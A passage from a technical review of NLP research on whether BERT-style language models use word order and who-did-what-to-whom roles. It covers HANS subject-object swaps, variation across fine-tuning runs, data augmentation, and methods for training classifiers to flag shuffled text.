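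In a very short clause, the control can itself reverse the roles, because moving each noun two places turns "dogs chase cats" into "cats chase dogs". The label still records the original role, so a correct reading of the new sentence is marked wrong. The control also doesn't rule out that the model treats the noun just before the verb as the subject. In ordinary active English sentences, this rule gives nearly the same answers as the grammar, so the swap can't distinguish them.

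These results are for pretrained BERT, and GPT-2 behaved similarly. The researchers trained the probing classifiers to find subjects and objects, so the results don't show whether a model uses the same information when it answers a question about meaning.

### Swapped sentences in natural language inference

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset, predict "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. They used a dataset called HANS to test this lexical overlap heuristic and two narrower versions, for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise or one of its constituents. HANS has thirty templates with 1,000 examples each. For each of the three heuristics, five templates produce examples where it gives the right answer and five produce examples where it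 fails.

In the subject-object swap template, the premise might be "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". The correct label is always "non-entailment". It is often unclear whether such a pair is neutral or a contradiction, so HANS has only two labels, and the researchers counted a model's answer of either "neutral" or "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

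BERT fine-tuned on MNLI got 0% of the swap examples right, but it correctly labelled nearly all the examples where the heuristic works. Random guessing would score 50% on both, so BERT was consistently answering "entailment". People found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowdworkers were about equally accurate on the entailed examples (75%) and the others (77%). Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

The training data does little to discourage the heuristic. MNLI has 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle them by learning about negation. That leaves 128 examples out of 392,702. Getting all of them wrong would lower training accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points.

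### One hundred fine-tuning runs

The score of 0% came from a single fine-tuned BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classification layer.

On the MNLI development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS examples where overlap is misleading, they differed enormously:

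| Construction | Example (hypothesis does not follow) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist / The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors / The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw / The banker called the tourists | 9% | 33% | 67% |
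| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists / The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers / The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The standard deviation for the swap was 17 points, about as large as the mean. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how BERT handles swapped sentences, and a comparison between two models with one run each could easily favor either one. MNLI accuracy doesn't show this variation, since it is nearly identical in every run.

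According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs fall into two groups, one that does relatively well on the overlap examples and one that behaves much like a bag-of-words model. Later work found that the groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. Fine-tuning seems to reach one of several solutions that fit MNLI about equally well but differ in how much they use word order.

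### Adding inverted sentences to the training data

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, compared two explanations for the failures. BERT's pretrained vectors might lack the necessary syntactic information, or they might contain it, but the model doesn't learn from MNLI that inference depends on it. If the second explanation is right, training on a few examples of one construction should help, and the benefit should spread to other constructions.

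The best method used a single MNLI hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as the premise. The team swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the pair neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the MNLI training set and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each size. Some labels were wrong, because a sentence like "The buyer met the seller" entails "The seller met the buyer". Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

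Accuracy on the HANS swap rose from 19% to 53% with 101 pairs and to 100% with 405. Adding shuffled pairs with random labels had no reliable effect, so the model needed examples where word order changed the meaning.

The perfect score may overstate what the model learned. In the added pairs, the two sentences contain practically the same words and the label is always neutral, so the model could learn to predict "non-entailment" whenever the words match. PAWS has a similar weakness. HANS contains no entailed pair with exactly the same words in another order, so testing on it would not reveal whether the model uses this rule.

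The other constructions are more useful because HANS has both entailed and non-entailed examples of them. A model that had only become more likely to answer "non-entailment" would gain accuracy on the non-entailed examples and lose it on the entailed ones. The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after the team added the 1,215 pairs. The last column is the mean of the two accuracies.

| Construction | Non-entailed examples | Entailed examples | Mean (derived) |
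|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19% → 100% | None | – |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| Relative clause with "who" | 33% → 83% | 98% → 76% | 65.5% → 79.5% |
| Conjunction | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
| Passive | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |
| All overlap examples | 28% → 73% | 96% → 77% | 62% → 75% |

The gain on non-entailed overlap examples is 45 points, but the mean rises by only 13, so part of the improvement is a general shift towards "non-entailment". The rest is still substantial and extends to prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which the added pairs did not include. This supports the view that BERT already had much of the information, at least for these constructions.

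Passives are the exception. The model was no better than guessing on them before and worse afterwards, and passive training examples did not help. Min's team suggest that pretrained BERT may represent passives poorly.

The earlier HANS study had also added about 30,000 training examples covering all thirty templates. Most models then did very well on new examples from the same templates. The exception was a model that uses no word order, which still failed on examples that can't be solved from the words alone. This confirms that solving those examples requires word order, but a model trained on every template might have memorised the templates.

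### From the noun's vector to the label

A model can encode the roles and still give answers that don't reflect them, because the classification layer receives only the vector at the classification token. The role information that Papadimitriou's team found is in the vectors of the nouns. To solve a HANS swap, attention has to carry the roles from the nouns to that token, and the network has to compare the premise's roles with the hypothesis's. Filling in hidden words gives BERT little training in such comparisons. Fine-tuning could teach them, but on MNLI, word overlap predicts nearly all the relevant labels.

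The hundred runs fit this account, since they all began with the same pretrained information but scored very differently on the swap. It also fits that a few hundred pairs were enough to change the behaviour. The evidence is indirect, however, because none of these studies trained a role probe on the fine-tuned models that failed. Fine-tuning may also weaken the information itself. Comparing the noun vectors of a run that scored 0% with those of a run that scored 66% would help settle the question.

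Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, provide some evidence about where BERT keeps the information. They studied BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon without task-specific training. They used 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly be the rescuer. They compared the vector for each sentence with the vectors for two altered versions:

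- "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same roles in a different construction.
- "The author saved the lawyer" has the opposite roles in the same construction.

In all four models, the sentence with the opposite roles was closer to the original, but people who rated the same pairs judged the other sentence more similar. For BERT, the team used the vector at the classification token, as a fine-tuned classifier does.

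Similarity also reflects everything else in the vector, such as the effect of the added "was" and "by", so the models might still encode roles faintly. The team therefore trained linear classifiers to judge whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. The sentences came in twelve constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", and the team tested the classifiers on two constructions missing from their training data. Most scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

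BERT's attention weights were more informative. A classifier using the weights of one attention head in layer 11 was right 79% of the time. In that head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most constructions, whether active or passive. So BERT computes something close to roles, but little of it reaches the sentence vector in a form a linear classifier can use.

Papadimitriou's more positive results are compatible with this. Their classifiers used the nouns themselves, could combine features nonlinearly, and had to identify a grammatical subject. Denning's team tested for the agent, which is the subject of an active sentence but not of a passive one.

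A study of small models that generate text from left to right shows how much fine-tuning can add. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four models from scratch and tested them on questions such as "Who took a walk?" about a given sentence. They scored the overlap between the predicted and correct answers with F1. The largest model scored 65.8 after full fine-tuning and 44.7 when they kept its transformer layers frozen. An untrained network of the same size, with the same parts trainable, scored 26.1. Pretraining therefore supplied

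(44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) ≈ 47%

of the gain over the untrained network. The two researchers distinguish information that a probe can decode from information that pretraining put into the weights. The probe can learn part of the task itself, so only the gain over an untrained network is good evidence about pretraining. Their sentences were ordinary ones, such as "The dog took a long walk in the park", where the words alone often suggest who did what, so the score doesn't isolate word order.

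### Predicting a verb after a role reversal

Researchers can also test roles without training a classifier, by having a pretrained model fill in a missing word. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) used 88 sentence beginnings from an experiment on people. One is "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", with the next word left blank, and its partner swaps "customer" and "waitress". "Served" fits the first much better than the second. BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability in the appropriate context for 75.0% of the items and BERT-large for 86.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the difference had to exceed 0.01, the figures fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. In people's completions, the probability differed by 0.233 on average, so Ettinger concluded that BERT distinguishes the roles, but less sharply than people do.

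The stricter criterion also depends on the verb's overall probability, not just on roles. If a model gives a verb a probability of 0.009 in the right context and 0.0001 in the other, the verb is 90 times more likely in the right context, but the model still fails because it gave most of the probability to other verbs in both. Ettinger's examples suggest that the problem is partly one of event knowledge. BERT-large ranked "served" first in both restaurant sentences, with a probability 0.6 higher in the appropriate one, and ranked no better verb above it for what a customer might do to a waitress.

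Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, compared such swaps with other changes. For each item, they measured

effect = log₂ ( P(verb | plausible context) / P(verb | implausible context) )

so an effect of 1 means that the verb is twice as likely in the plausible context. They tested versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 120 swaps, and on 120 items where a different noun made the verb implausible. The effect was smaller for the swaps in every model. It was largest when the researchers changed the verb's form, as in "The hearty meal was devoured" and "The hearty meal was devouring".

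People's early brain responses are similarly weak for the swaps and the changed verbs, so the models don't follow the human pattern. Lee's team suggest that the models rely on specific words. The models did worst on the swap, which is the only one of the three changes that keeps every word the same. The swaps come from the same human experiment as Ettinger's items, so the two studies are not independent.

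### Clues that can stand in for roles

Swapping two nouns can make a sentence describe something impossible, such as an onion chopping a chef, and a model might react to the impossibility instead of to the roles. In an inference task, it could reject "The book read the student" because the hypothesis is absurd, without comparing it with the premise. It might also make the opposite error, treating the absurd sentence as a mistake and answering as if the roles were normal. Pham's swaps of two random nouns in a sentence don't rule out either error.

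Many impossible swaps involve animacy, which is whether a noun names a living being. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) compared the probabilities that five pretrained models gave to the two sentences in each of 1,215 pairs. The models almost always gave possible sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than impossible ones like "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent in favoring likely events over unlikely ones when both participants were people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Success on the impossible swaps may depend largely on the fact that laptops don't buy things, although the model still needs word order to identify the buyer.

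Lee's team raise the same objection to Papadimitriou's study, whose swaps did not control for animacy. Animacy doesn't account for the main result, because each noun is compared with itself and has the same animacy in both positions, but the missing control limits how far the result extends to sentences about two people.

Swapped pairs also have the highest possible word overlap, so a model that answers "entailment" may lack order information, or it may have that information but give more weight to the overlap.

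Models can also learn to treat a fixed template as a clue to the label. When the HANS paper left some constructions out of the added training data, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives. The remaining data still included non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". Min's team reduced this risk by swapping the subject and object in varied MNLI sentences instead of filling in templates.

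### Reversible sentences

Reversible sentences remain plausible when the subject and object are swapped, which removes the first two clues. HANS uses nouns such as "doctor" and "lawyer" with verbs that suit either as subject. But the verb must not be symmetric, like "met".

To control for overlap as well, the test needs both constructions and both answers. Suppose the premise is "The nurse called the doctor":

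| Hypothesis | Correct answer | Word-overlap rule | First-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse called the doctor | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| The doctor called the nurse | Non-entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment |
| The doctor was called by the nurse | Entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment |
| The nurse was called by the doctor | Non-entailment | Entailment | Entailment |

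Here the word-overlap rule predicts "entailment" for every hypothesis that repeats the premise's main words. The first-noun rule predicts it when both sentences begin with the same noun. Each rule gets two of the four hypotheses right, as does a model that always gives the same answer. *ROLECUE* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, uses sentences that mention the patient first for the same reason, in six languages including German, Turkish and Japanese.

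A model could still pass all four by combining the two clues and labelling the meaning as the same if the nouns change order and "by" appears, or if neither happens. Denning's team used twelve constructions so that no such rule would work for all of them.

### Phrases and roles in one grid

Whether a rearrangement keeps phrases whole is separate from how it affects the roles. The grid below shows both for rearrangements of "The nurse called the doctor in the kitchen". Phrases count as kept if "the nurse", "the doctor" and "in the kitchen" all stay whole. Suppose a fine-tuned paraphrase classifier compares each rearrangement with the original.

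| Phrases | Roles | Rearrangement | If the model answers "same meaning" | If it answers "different meaning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | In the kitchen the nurse called the doctor | Pass, but a bag-of-words model also passes | Fail: the model reacts to moved words although the event is the same |
| Kept | Swapped | The doctor called the nurse in the kitchen | Fail: the classifier did not use order to find the roles | Pass: evidence that it did, if it also passes the row above |
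| Kept | Lost | Called in the kitchen the nurse the doctor | No correct answer; it may have guessed the original or matched words | It may react to the missing roles or the bad grammar |
| Broken | Kept | The nurse called the in doctor the kitchen | Reasonable if it repaired the sentence, but word matching has the same result | It is sensitive to broken phrases or bad grammar |
| Broken | Swapped | The doctor called the in nurse the kitchen | Probably a fail, since a reader who repairs the sentence finds the roles reversed | It may react to the roles, the phrases or the grammar |
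| Broken | Lost | Kitchen the called in nurse doctor the the | No correct answer; the words were enough to produce this label | It may react to the missing order or the bad grammar |

Only the first two rows have a clear correct answer, and a test needs both. A bag-of-words model passes only the first, and a model that answers "different" whenever any word has moved passes only the second. Passing both is good evidence that a model uses word order, but it can pass by using only the order of "nurse" and "doctor", so a test of roles should also include passives.

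The first row is slightly flawed because "in the kitchen" could originally describe which doctor the nurse called, but at the front of the sentence it can only describe where the call took place. A phrase without this ambiguity, such as "on Monday", would be better.

The second row belongs to both families of probes. Exchanging "the nurse" and "the doctor" preserves phrases, because it moves two whole constituents, and it also reverses who called whom. But a role swap can break phrases. Papadimitriou's program exchanged only the nouns, so "A girl raises her hand" became "A hand raises her girl," with "her" now attached to "girl" instead of "hand."

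How to read the grid also depends on the model. For a pretrained model with no task labels, researchers can measure how far the vectors move, and a large change in the second row would be appropriate. For a fine-tuned classifier, a fail in that row means the predicted label was wrong, but the encoder may still have represented the roles. A role probe on the noun vectors, or further training on a few hundred reversible pairs, could help show whether it did.

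## Training models to notice shuffled input

Min's team taught BERT to react to reversed roles by adding a few hundred inverted sentences to its training data. Four other groups tried to make models react to scrambled text of any kind, because they thought a reliable model should not confidently label a jumble of words. Their methods largely work, but there is much less evidence that the trained models use word order when they read ordinary sentences.

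### Raising uncertainty on scrambled pairs

Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and added one shuffled copy of every training pair. On the intact pairs, training raised the probability of the correct label as usual. On the shuffled copies, it raised the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the labels:

H = − Σ p(y) log p(y)

With three labels and natural logarithms, entropy is 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three are equal. A model can be confident on intact pairs and uncertain on shuffled ones only if it can tell them apart.

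The training did not reduce accuracy on MNLI, which went from 90.5% to 90.8%. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle (Ω_max) fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. It also fell to about 33% on SNLI and ANLI, which the model had not trained on. A model that gives every shuffle the same label scores one third, and even a very uncertain model can do this, so the method had little room to go lower.

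Ω_max is calculated only from predicted labels, so it doesn't show how even the probabilities became. This matters in practice because someone who sees only the label "neutral" cannot tell that the input was shuffled.

### A confidence threshold or an extra label

If a model is less confident on shuffled text, a program can reject every input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. Gupta and colleagues tried this on ordinary RoBERTa classifiers, and again after three more passes of training to raise the entropy on invalid inputs. They also tried adding an "invalid" label to the task and training on intact and invalid examples together.

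The table gives accuracy on intact examples, then the percentage of invalid inputs each method caught. The invalid inputs came from all nine of the group's transformations, some of which delete or replace words, so these percentages cover more than shuffling.

| Task | Ordinary model's accuracy | Threshold only | Entropy training and threshold | Extra label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3 | 83.4 / 58.0 | 86.1 / 89.2 | 85.4 / 97.1 |
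| SNLI | 90.9 | 88.0 / 54.7 | 89.7 / 93.5 | 90.9 / 98.4 |
| QQP | 90.7 | 90.3 / 29.2 | 90.3 / 88.7 | 90.1 / 95.2 |
| MRPC | 89.5 | 89.5 / 36.8 | 88.2 / 99.4 | 88.7 / 99.8 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 90.4 / 35.8 | 92.7 / 95.4 | 92.8 / 96.4 |

A confidence threshold alone works badly because the ordinary models are almost as confident on invalid inputs as on intact ones. On QQP, their average confidence was 98.8% on invalid inputs and 98.9% on intact ones. The gap is wider on MNLI, but the threshold lowered accuracy there by nearly four points, presumably because it also rejected difficult intact pairs.

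The extra label caught the most invalid inputs on every task. Gupta's group summarise their results as robustness without a drop in performance, which is slightly generous, since accuracy fell by 1.9 points on MNLI (about 180 of the 9,815 pairs) and by 1.3 points on SST-2. They also found that training on one transformation helped a model recognise others it had not been trained on.

### Forced Invalidation

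Al-Negheimish and colleagues also added an "invalid" label, but trained it only on shuffled examples. Their method, Forced Invalidation, adds one shuffled example for every intact one, with equal shares of 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram shuffles. They tested it on NLI, CoLA, SWAG (choosing the most likely ending for a described scene) and DROP (reading questions that often require counting or arithmetic). DROP has no fixed list of labels, so they added a module that decides whether the question or the passage is shuffled.

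The table shows the percentage of inputs that the trained models marked as invalid. The researchers shuffled the question in DROP, the premise in the inference tasks and the single sentence in each CoLA example.

| Task | Intact | 3-gram shuffle | 2-gram shuffle | 1-gram shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (a BERT-base model) | 0.2 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| RTE | 0.4 | 94.6 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
| MNLI | 1.4 | 94.5 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
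| ANLI, first round | 0.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CoLA | 2.3 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 97.9 |

The ANLI result is notable because the model had trained on MNLI. But ANLI premises are long, with a median of 54 words, so a shuffle leaves many broken joins to detect. The model caught 95.2% of 3-gram shuffles of the hypotheses, which have a median of 10 words.

Some of the shuffled sentences that a model fails to flag may not be mistakes. Suppose a program cuts "On Monday afternoon the nurse called us" into blocks of three words and moves the first block to the end. The result, "the nurse called us on Monday afternoon", is good English, but the method labels it invalid.

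Forced Invalidation worked less well on SWAG. The researchers added "is invalid" as an extra ending during training but removed it for the test, expecting the model to guess when the words were shuffled. It did so when they shuffled the endings, but shuffling the opening sentence had little effect. They found that a model that never sees the opening sentence still picks the right ending 60% of the time. The test design may also partly explain the small effect, because a model that had recognised the shuffled opening could no longer choose "is invalid" and still had to rank four intact endings.

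### A preliminary real-or-fake task

Pham and colleagues had seen that models fine-tuned on CoLA were very sensitive to shuffling, so they first trained RoBERTa on a similar task, telling real sentences from fake ones in which they had swapped two random words. RoBERTa classified about 95% of the held-out sentences correctly. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on the target task as usual, with no extra label.

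The table shows the Word-Order Sensitivity score under 1-gram shuffles, which is 0 if no prediction changes and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. It also shows the change in accuracy on unshuffled examples, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Sensitivity, ordinary RoBERTa | Sensitivity after the preliminary task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.38 | 0.72 | +1.01 |
| MRPC | 0.32 | 0.54 | +0.06 |
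| SST-2 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.28 |
| QQP | 0.25 | 0.46 | +0.07 |
| QNLI | 0.18 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

Sensitivity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2, but accuracy rose very little. The largest gain, on RTE, was about three of the 277 examples. Pham's group conclude that greater sensitivity directly improves performance, but such small gains fit the other evidence that these tasks seldom depend on word order.

The extra sensitivity may be a disadvantage on SST-2, because a scrambled review usually keeps its sentiment, and changing the answer is then a mistake. SST-2 was also the only task where average accuracy on intact text fell.

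The preliminary task also has unreliable labels. A random swap can produce a well-formed sentence such as "The onion chopped the chef", which is labeled fake. If the original is reversible, like "The nurse called the doctor", the swapped sentence contains no sign of the change. The training set had equal numbers of real and fake sentences, so an accuracy of 95% means that the model could have mistaken up to 10% of the fakes for real sentences, possibly including some like these.

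Al-Negheimish and colleagues tried a similar preliminary step with shuffled Wikipedia sentences before training the model on DROP, but the model still gave the same answers when the questions were scrambled. They concluded that models need an explicit way to flag invalid input. The second round of training also doesn't reward a model for retaining what it learned in the first, which may explain why the effect varies between studies.

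### Detecting disorder and using order

Recognising that a text is scrambled is a different skill from using word order to understand it, and a model can have one without the other. Four hypothetical NLI models illustrate this, using the premise "The nurse called the doctor".

| Model | Answer to "called doctor the nurse the" | Answer to "The doctor called the nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Matches words | Entailment | Entailment (wrong) |
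| Flags scrambled text, otherwise matches words | Invalid | Entailment (wrong) |
| Repairs scrambled text, then compares roles | Entailment | Non-entailment |
| Flags scrambled text, otherwise compares roles | Invalid | Non-entailment |

A shuffling test gives the second model a perfect score and the third model a zero, although only the third distinguishes who called whom. A role swap passes the second model's check because "The doctor called the nurse" is well formed, and the swap is detectable only by comparing the sentence with the premise.

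BERT-based classifiers fine-tuned on CoLA reject most shuffled sentences without ever training on shuffles, while BERT fine-tuned on MNLI often accepts role swaps. Both start from the same kind of pretrained network, so the ability to recognise disorder is probably already there, and training with an "invalid" label teaches the model to use it. Results from newer models are consistent with this. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, scrambling one model's input lowered its representational similarity to another model about as much as replacing the sentence with a word list did.

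Tests on well-formed sentences are needed to find out whether the training also improves the use of order. Among the four groups' main results there is one such test, by Al-Negheimish and colleagues on HANS, and none on PAWS. The HANS results for BERT are mixed:

| Part of HANS | Non-entailed pairs | Entailed pairs | Mean (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | 0.6% → 38.1% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 50.3% → 68.9% |
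| Hypothesis is a constituent of the premise | 2.7% → 11.5% | 100% → 99.6% | 51.3% → 55.5% |

The gain is large on non-entailed pairs such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", and the model did not make more mistakes on entailed pairs. Perhaps learning to detect 3-gram shuffles makes a model more sensitive to how neighbouring groups of words fit together. The paper does not explain how "invalid" answers on HANS were scored. If they were counted as "non-entailment", some of the gain could come from sentences wrongly judged invalid.

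The remaining part of HANS, lexical overlap, is the most relevant because it includes the subject-object swap. Al-Negheimish's group report a substantial gain on its non-entailed pairs but a loss on the entailed ones, so part of the gain may reflect a general shift towards predicting "non-entailment". They averaged three runs. Across the 100 ordinary BERT runs by McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, while accuracy on the other parts of HANS was fairly stable. Chance variation between runs could therefore explain some of the improvement on lexical overlap, but is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.6% to 38.1% elsewhere in HANS.

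A good score on HANS is not conclusive either. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) compares two models designed to do well on HANS, using a method that measures how much word order contributes to an answer. One model treated the difference in order between premise and hypothesis as evidence for "non-entailment", while the other had mostly shifted its decision boundary to predict "non-entailment" more readily. On a modified version of HANS, the first scored 94% and the second 64%. The original BERT scored 100%, which suggests that "entailment" was the right answer in the modified version.

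### When to reject and when to tolerate

A model is clearly right to reject shuffled input when the words could have come from sentences with different answers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues give the example "red more, balls cubes Which do or we shiny have blue and?" This could come from "Which do we have more, red balls or shiny and blue cubes?" or from the same question with "balls" and "cubes" exchanged, so a model that answers has to guess which question the person meant. The shuffled RTE sentence about 33.5 million people living in Tokyo has only one sensible reading, so rejecting it would lose a correct answer.

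This suggests that whether the plausible originals all have the same label is a better criterion than whether the words are in order. None of the four remedies uses this criterion, since they train models to reject or doubt nearly every shuffle.

Rejection could also improve security. Gupta and colleagues note that other researchers copied BERT-like models by collecting their answers to meaningless queries, which would be harder if the models refused to answer. They want models to tolerate small changes and reject large ones. But they tested only large ones, so their results do not show how large a change must be before a trained model rejects the input.

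The cost of rejection depends on how common scrambled input is. Suppose that one in 1,000 inputs to an NLI system is scrambled, and that the system has the MNLI rates from the table above. It would catch nearly every scramble, but it would also reject

999 × 0.0136 ≈ 14

ordinary inputs for each one. Half of the training examples in Forced Invalidation are shuffled, a far higher share than most systems would meet in use. The false alarm rate also comes from ordinary test sentences. It might be higher for hurried messages, learners' English or unusual but correct word orders.

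People often recover meaning from text with small errors without noticing them, and newer language models can do some of this too. *Word Form Matters* (2025) finds that large language models gradually recover the meaning of words with scrambled inner letters from layer to layer, though less well as the scrambling increases. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) finds that models given scrambled versions of expressions with one conventional order often explain the meaning correctly but fail to restore the exact order. For many uses the meaning is enough. A model that rejects scrambled input is useless when a publisher releases only shuffled text or word counts to protect privacy, as in Hessel and Schofield's experiments.

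Languages with free word order are a harder case, because a different order may not be an error. *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) gives the Czech example "Robot maluje kočku" ("The robot paints the cat"). The ending of "kočku" marks the cat as the object, so all six word orders are grammatical and have the same core meaning. Every 1-gram shuffle of this sentence is therefore acceptable Czech, but Forced Invalidation would label them all invalid. Al-Negheimish's group report that their method also works on Arabic, but they measured whether the model flags shuffles, not whether it accepts legitimate alternative orders.

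Pretrained models do not seem to account for differences in word-order freedom between languages by themselves. Mayer Martins and colleagues trained small text-generating models from scratch on ten European languages with the words of each sentence rearranged. This made the text harder to predict in every language, and languages with free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were no more robust as a group than those with fixed order. Feldman and colleagues found that mBERT and XLM-R do use word endings, since replacing every word with its dictionary form lowered their accuracy at filling in hidden words in German, Spanish and Russian. But scrambling all the words reduced accuracy to almost zero in Russian as well, so the endings did not make up for the lost order. Such scrambling breaks up phrases, which even Russian does not freely allow, so this result does not show how the models would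 treat an order that a Russian speaker might choose. To train a model to reject only real errors in such a language, researchers would need speakers to judge which shuffled sentences are actually wrong.
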